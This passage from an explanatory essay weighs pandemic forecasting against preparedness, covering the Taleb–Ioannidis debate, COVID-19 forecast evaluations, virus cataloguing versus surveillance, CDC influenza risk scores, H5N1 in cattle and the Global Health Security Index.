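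They conclude that the size of the tail is reason enough to act, and that people should demand evidence that a contagious threat is harmless before relaxing. They would start with cheap measures that interrupt its spread, such as quarantine for travellers, limits on gatherings where one person can infect many, and masks. They see lockdowns as a consequence of skipping these measures.

### Ioannidis and the failed forecasts

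Taleb and colleagues were answering the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, who had declared in the same debate that COVID-19 forecasting had failed, blaming problems including poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. Cripps and Tanner had also helped test an early American model that officials followed closely. On some days, as many as 70 percent of states recorded death counts outside the 95 percent range the model had given a day earlier.

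Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner wanted forecasters to publish whole distributions and keep checking models against results. They also thought that anyone considering the worst case for the disease should consider the worst case for closures, including the damage to health and the economy. In March 2020 Ioannidis had warned that governments were taking drastic measures without reliable data. He gave an illustration in which 1 percent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 percent of those died, or about 10,000 people, but the actual US death toll exceeded a million.

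Taleb and colleagues replied that waiting for data is itself a decision. If cases double every three days, a two-week wait means about 25 times as many cases. They also objected to Ioannidis and other co-authors comparing the risk to people under 65 with the risk of driving. A crash doesn't cause more crashes in the next town, so a small risk to each driver stays small when added up over a country, while a small risk from a contagious disease may not. They added that a forecast can prompt people to prevent the outcome it predicts. If people respond to a forecast of 100,000 infections a day "if nothing changes", a lower count doesn't show that the forecast failed.

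The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both reject single-number forecasts, think the early models were a poor basis for policy, and want decision makers to consider extreme outcomes. They disagree about who must provide evidence when there is hardly any.

Taleb and colleagues make the stronger case on early measures that impose little burden, because little is lost if the measures prove unnecessary and better information arrives too late to act on. Their argument helps much less in deciding whether schools should close for a week or a year. If the possible loss has no limit, it justifies any measure, however burdensome, which is a general problem with worst-case planning. For burdensome measures that last for months, Ioannidis and his co-authors are right to ask how great the burden is and whether the data now support the measures.

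### Forecasts a few weeks ahead

Later COVID-19 forecasts were not complete failures. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups. A 2022 evaluation by Estee Cramer and colleagues covered 27 models and deaths reported up to October 2021. Each model gave a range of possible values, so the evaluators could check how far off its forecasts were and how often the reported number of deaths fell inside its range.

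A combination of all the models was the most consistently accurate. About two-thirds of the individual models beat a simple baseline that projected no change from this week to the next. Errors grew as the models forecast further ahead, and at 20 weeks they were three to five times as large as at one week.

Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because they follow infections by several weeks, so current case counts already reflect part of next month's toll. Cases have no comparable early signal. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead. Most beat the baseline overall, but while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the 95 percent ranges contained the true number less than half the time.

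Californian earthquake models had the same weakness on the days of the largest shocks. Forecasts are good when things go on much as before and much worse when they change, which is when a hospital manager most needs them. The hub's record also can't show whether the yearly chance of a new pandemic is 0.8 or 3 percent, because all its forecasts were about a pandemic that had already started.

### Finding the next virus or watching for it

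In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that pandemic funding should go to surveillance rather than prediction. They criticized a plan to catalogue the viruses of wild animals and pick out the dangerous ones. They noted that only a few of the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people have caused major epidemics this century. Viruses also evolve quickly, so a catalogue would go out of date. The three virologists preferred to monitor people, especially where people and animals live close together, and to sequence samples from unexplained illnesses quickly and share the results.

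Dennis Carroll, Peter Daszak and others planned that catalogue, the Global Virome Project. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses from the families of concern, and that 631,000 to 827,000 of these might be able to infect people. They thought most of the undiscovered viruses could be found in ten years for about $1.2 billion. They answered critics that the catalogue would help surveillance by showing where to look, and would let researchers begin work on vaccines for whole families of viruses.

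The catalogue is hard to use as a forecast because even an accurate test could flag far more harmless viruses than dangerous ones. Suppose that 70 of 700,000 candidate viruses could cause a pandemic, and that a laboratory test catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 63 dangerous viruses and about 7,000 harmless ones, too many to develop vaccines against them all.

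In 2021 Zoë Grange, Jonna Mazet and colleagues ranked 887 animal viruses by their risk of spreading to people, and the virus that causes COVID-19 came second, behind Lassa. Supporters of mapping can cite this result, but the ranking was made after the pandemic had begun, when the virus's dangers were already known, so it shows that the scores are sensible but not that they can predict. An earlier American programme, PREDICT, collected hundreds of new animal viruses over about a decade but did not find this one in time. In 2023 the US government closed a successor programme early, amid worries that collecting viruses could itself start an outbreak.

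Surveillance seems a better choice than prediction because it is useful whichever virus comes and at any credible yearly probability, but it does not guarantee containment. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the unusual pneumonia in December 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome in the second week of January, but by then infected travellers were leaving the city. The genome let vaccine makers start work within days. The warning did much less to stop the spread, because most governments had no agreed rule for responding to it.

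### Ranking influenza strains

Influenza is an easier case for prediction because it has caused several pandemics and researchers know which features matter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has used its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool since soon after the 2009 pandemic. Experts score a strain from 1 to 10 on ten features, such as how well it attaches to cells in the human airway, how easily it spreads between laboratory animals and how much immunity people already have. The CDC then uses weighted averages of the scores to rate how likely the strain is to start spreading easily between people and how much harm it would do if it did.

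The CDC says the tool doesn't predict pandemics. A strain with a score of 6 isn't twice as likely to cause one as a strain with a score of 3, and scores can't be converted into yearly probabilities. Officials use the ranking to decide which strains warrant a trial vaccine or a stockpile. That is a fair use of weak information, because choosing between strains only requires their order.

A strain of H7N9 bird flu from 2017 scored highest, with 6.5 for spread and 7.5 for harm. H7N9 infected more than 1,500 people in China, killed over a third of them and then almost disappeared after China vaccinated its poultry. The last flu pandemic, in 2009, came from a pig virus in North America while most planners were watching bird flu in Asia.

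H5N1 bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024. The CDC scored a strain from an infected Texan at about 5.8 for spread and 6.1 for harm, both of which it calls moderate. A strain taken from a wild duck in 2021 had scored 4.4 and 5.1. By early 2025 the virus had infected about 70 Americans, mostly farm workers, and one had died.

Then human H5N1 cases in the United States almost stopped, and the CDC ended its emergency response in July 2025. Extending the late-2024 trend through 2025 would have greatly overestimated cases, although reduced testing may explain part of the fall. Forecasting sites also asked whether H5N1 would cause an official emergency or a pandemic during 2025, and it caused neither. One year without either is little evidence of forecasting skill, because that outcome is almost as likely under a 5 percent forecast as under a 1 percent forecast.

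The government's preparations changed more than the virus's scores did. A "moderate" rating didn't require the government to start or stop funding vaccines. In January 2025 it awarded the vaccine company Moderna about $590 million for work on pandemic influenza vaccines, and in May it cancelled the contract.

### Did preparation scores mean anything?

The case for preparing without a precise probability assumes that preparation works, and COVID-19 tested that assumption. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an outbreak. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th.

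Both top-scoring countries went on to have far more deaths than New Zealand. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths per person. A larger analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another.

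Reported deaths are a poor way to compare countries, however. Madhav and colleagues reproduce World Health Organization estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, for 2020 and 2021. The estimates show that death counts vary greatly depending on who does the counting.

| Region | Reported COVID-19 deaths per 10,000 people | Excess deaths per 10,000 people |
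|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 20 | 22 |
| India | 3.4 | 34 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.3 | 11 |

The North Atlantic countries did fifteen times worse than sub-Saharan Africa by reported deaths, but only twice as badly by excess deaths. Their populations are much older, which matters a great deal for a disease that mostly kills the old. REPPARE cautions that excess deaths also include people who died because of closures and lost income.

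In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues repeated the test using excess deaths and adjusting for age. This time, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths than their age structure implied. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to lead the index and so had an interest in the result, but any fair comparison needs both adjustments. The United States still did badly for a country at the top of the list. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws, but had no good way to measure whether leaders would use them or whether people would cooperate.

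This weakens the case for large spending more than the disagreement over the probability does. In the example above, spending $31.1 billion a year was worthwhile at a yearly probability of 1.6 percent if it would prevent a fifth of the loss. If it would prevent only a tenth, the probability would have to be at least 3.1 percent, which is higher than every estimate in the table. The evidence about the fraction of the loss that spending would prevent is at least as thin as the evidence about the probability.
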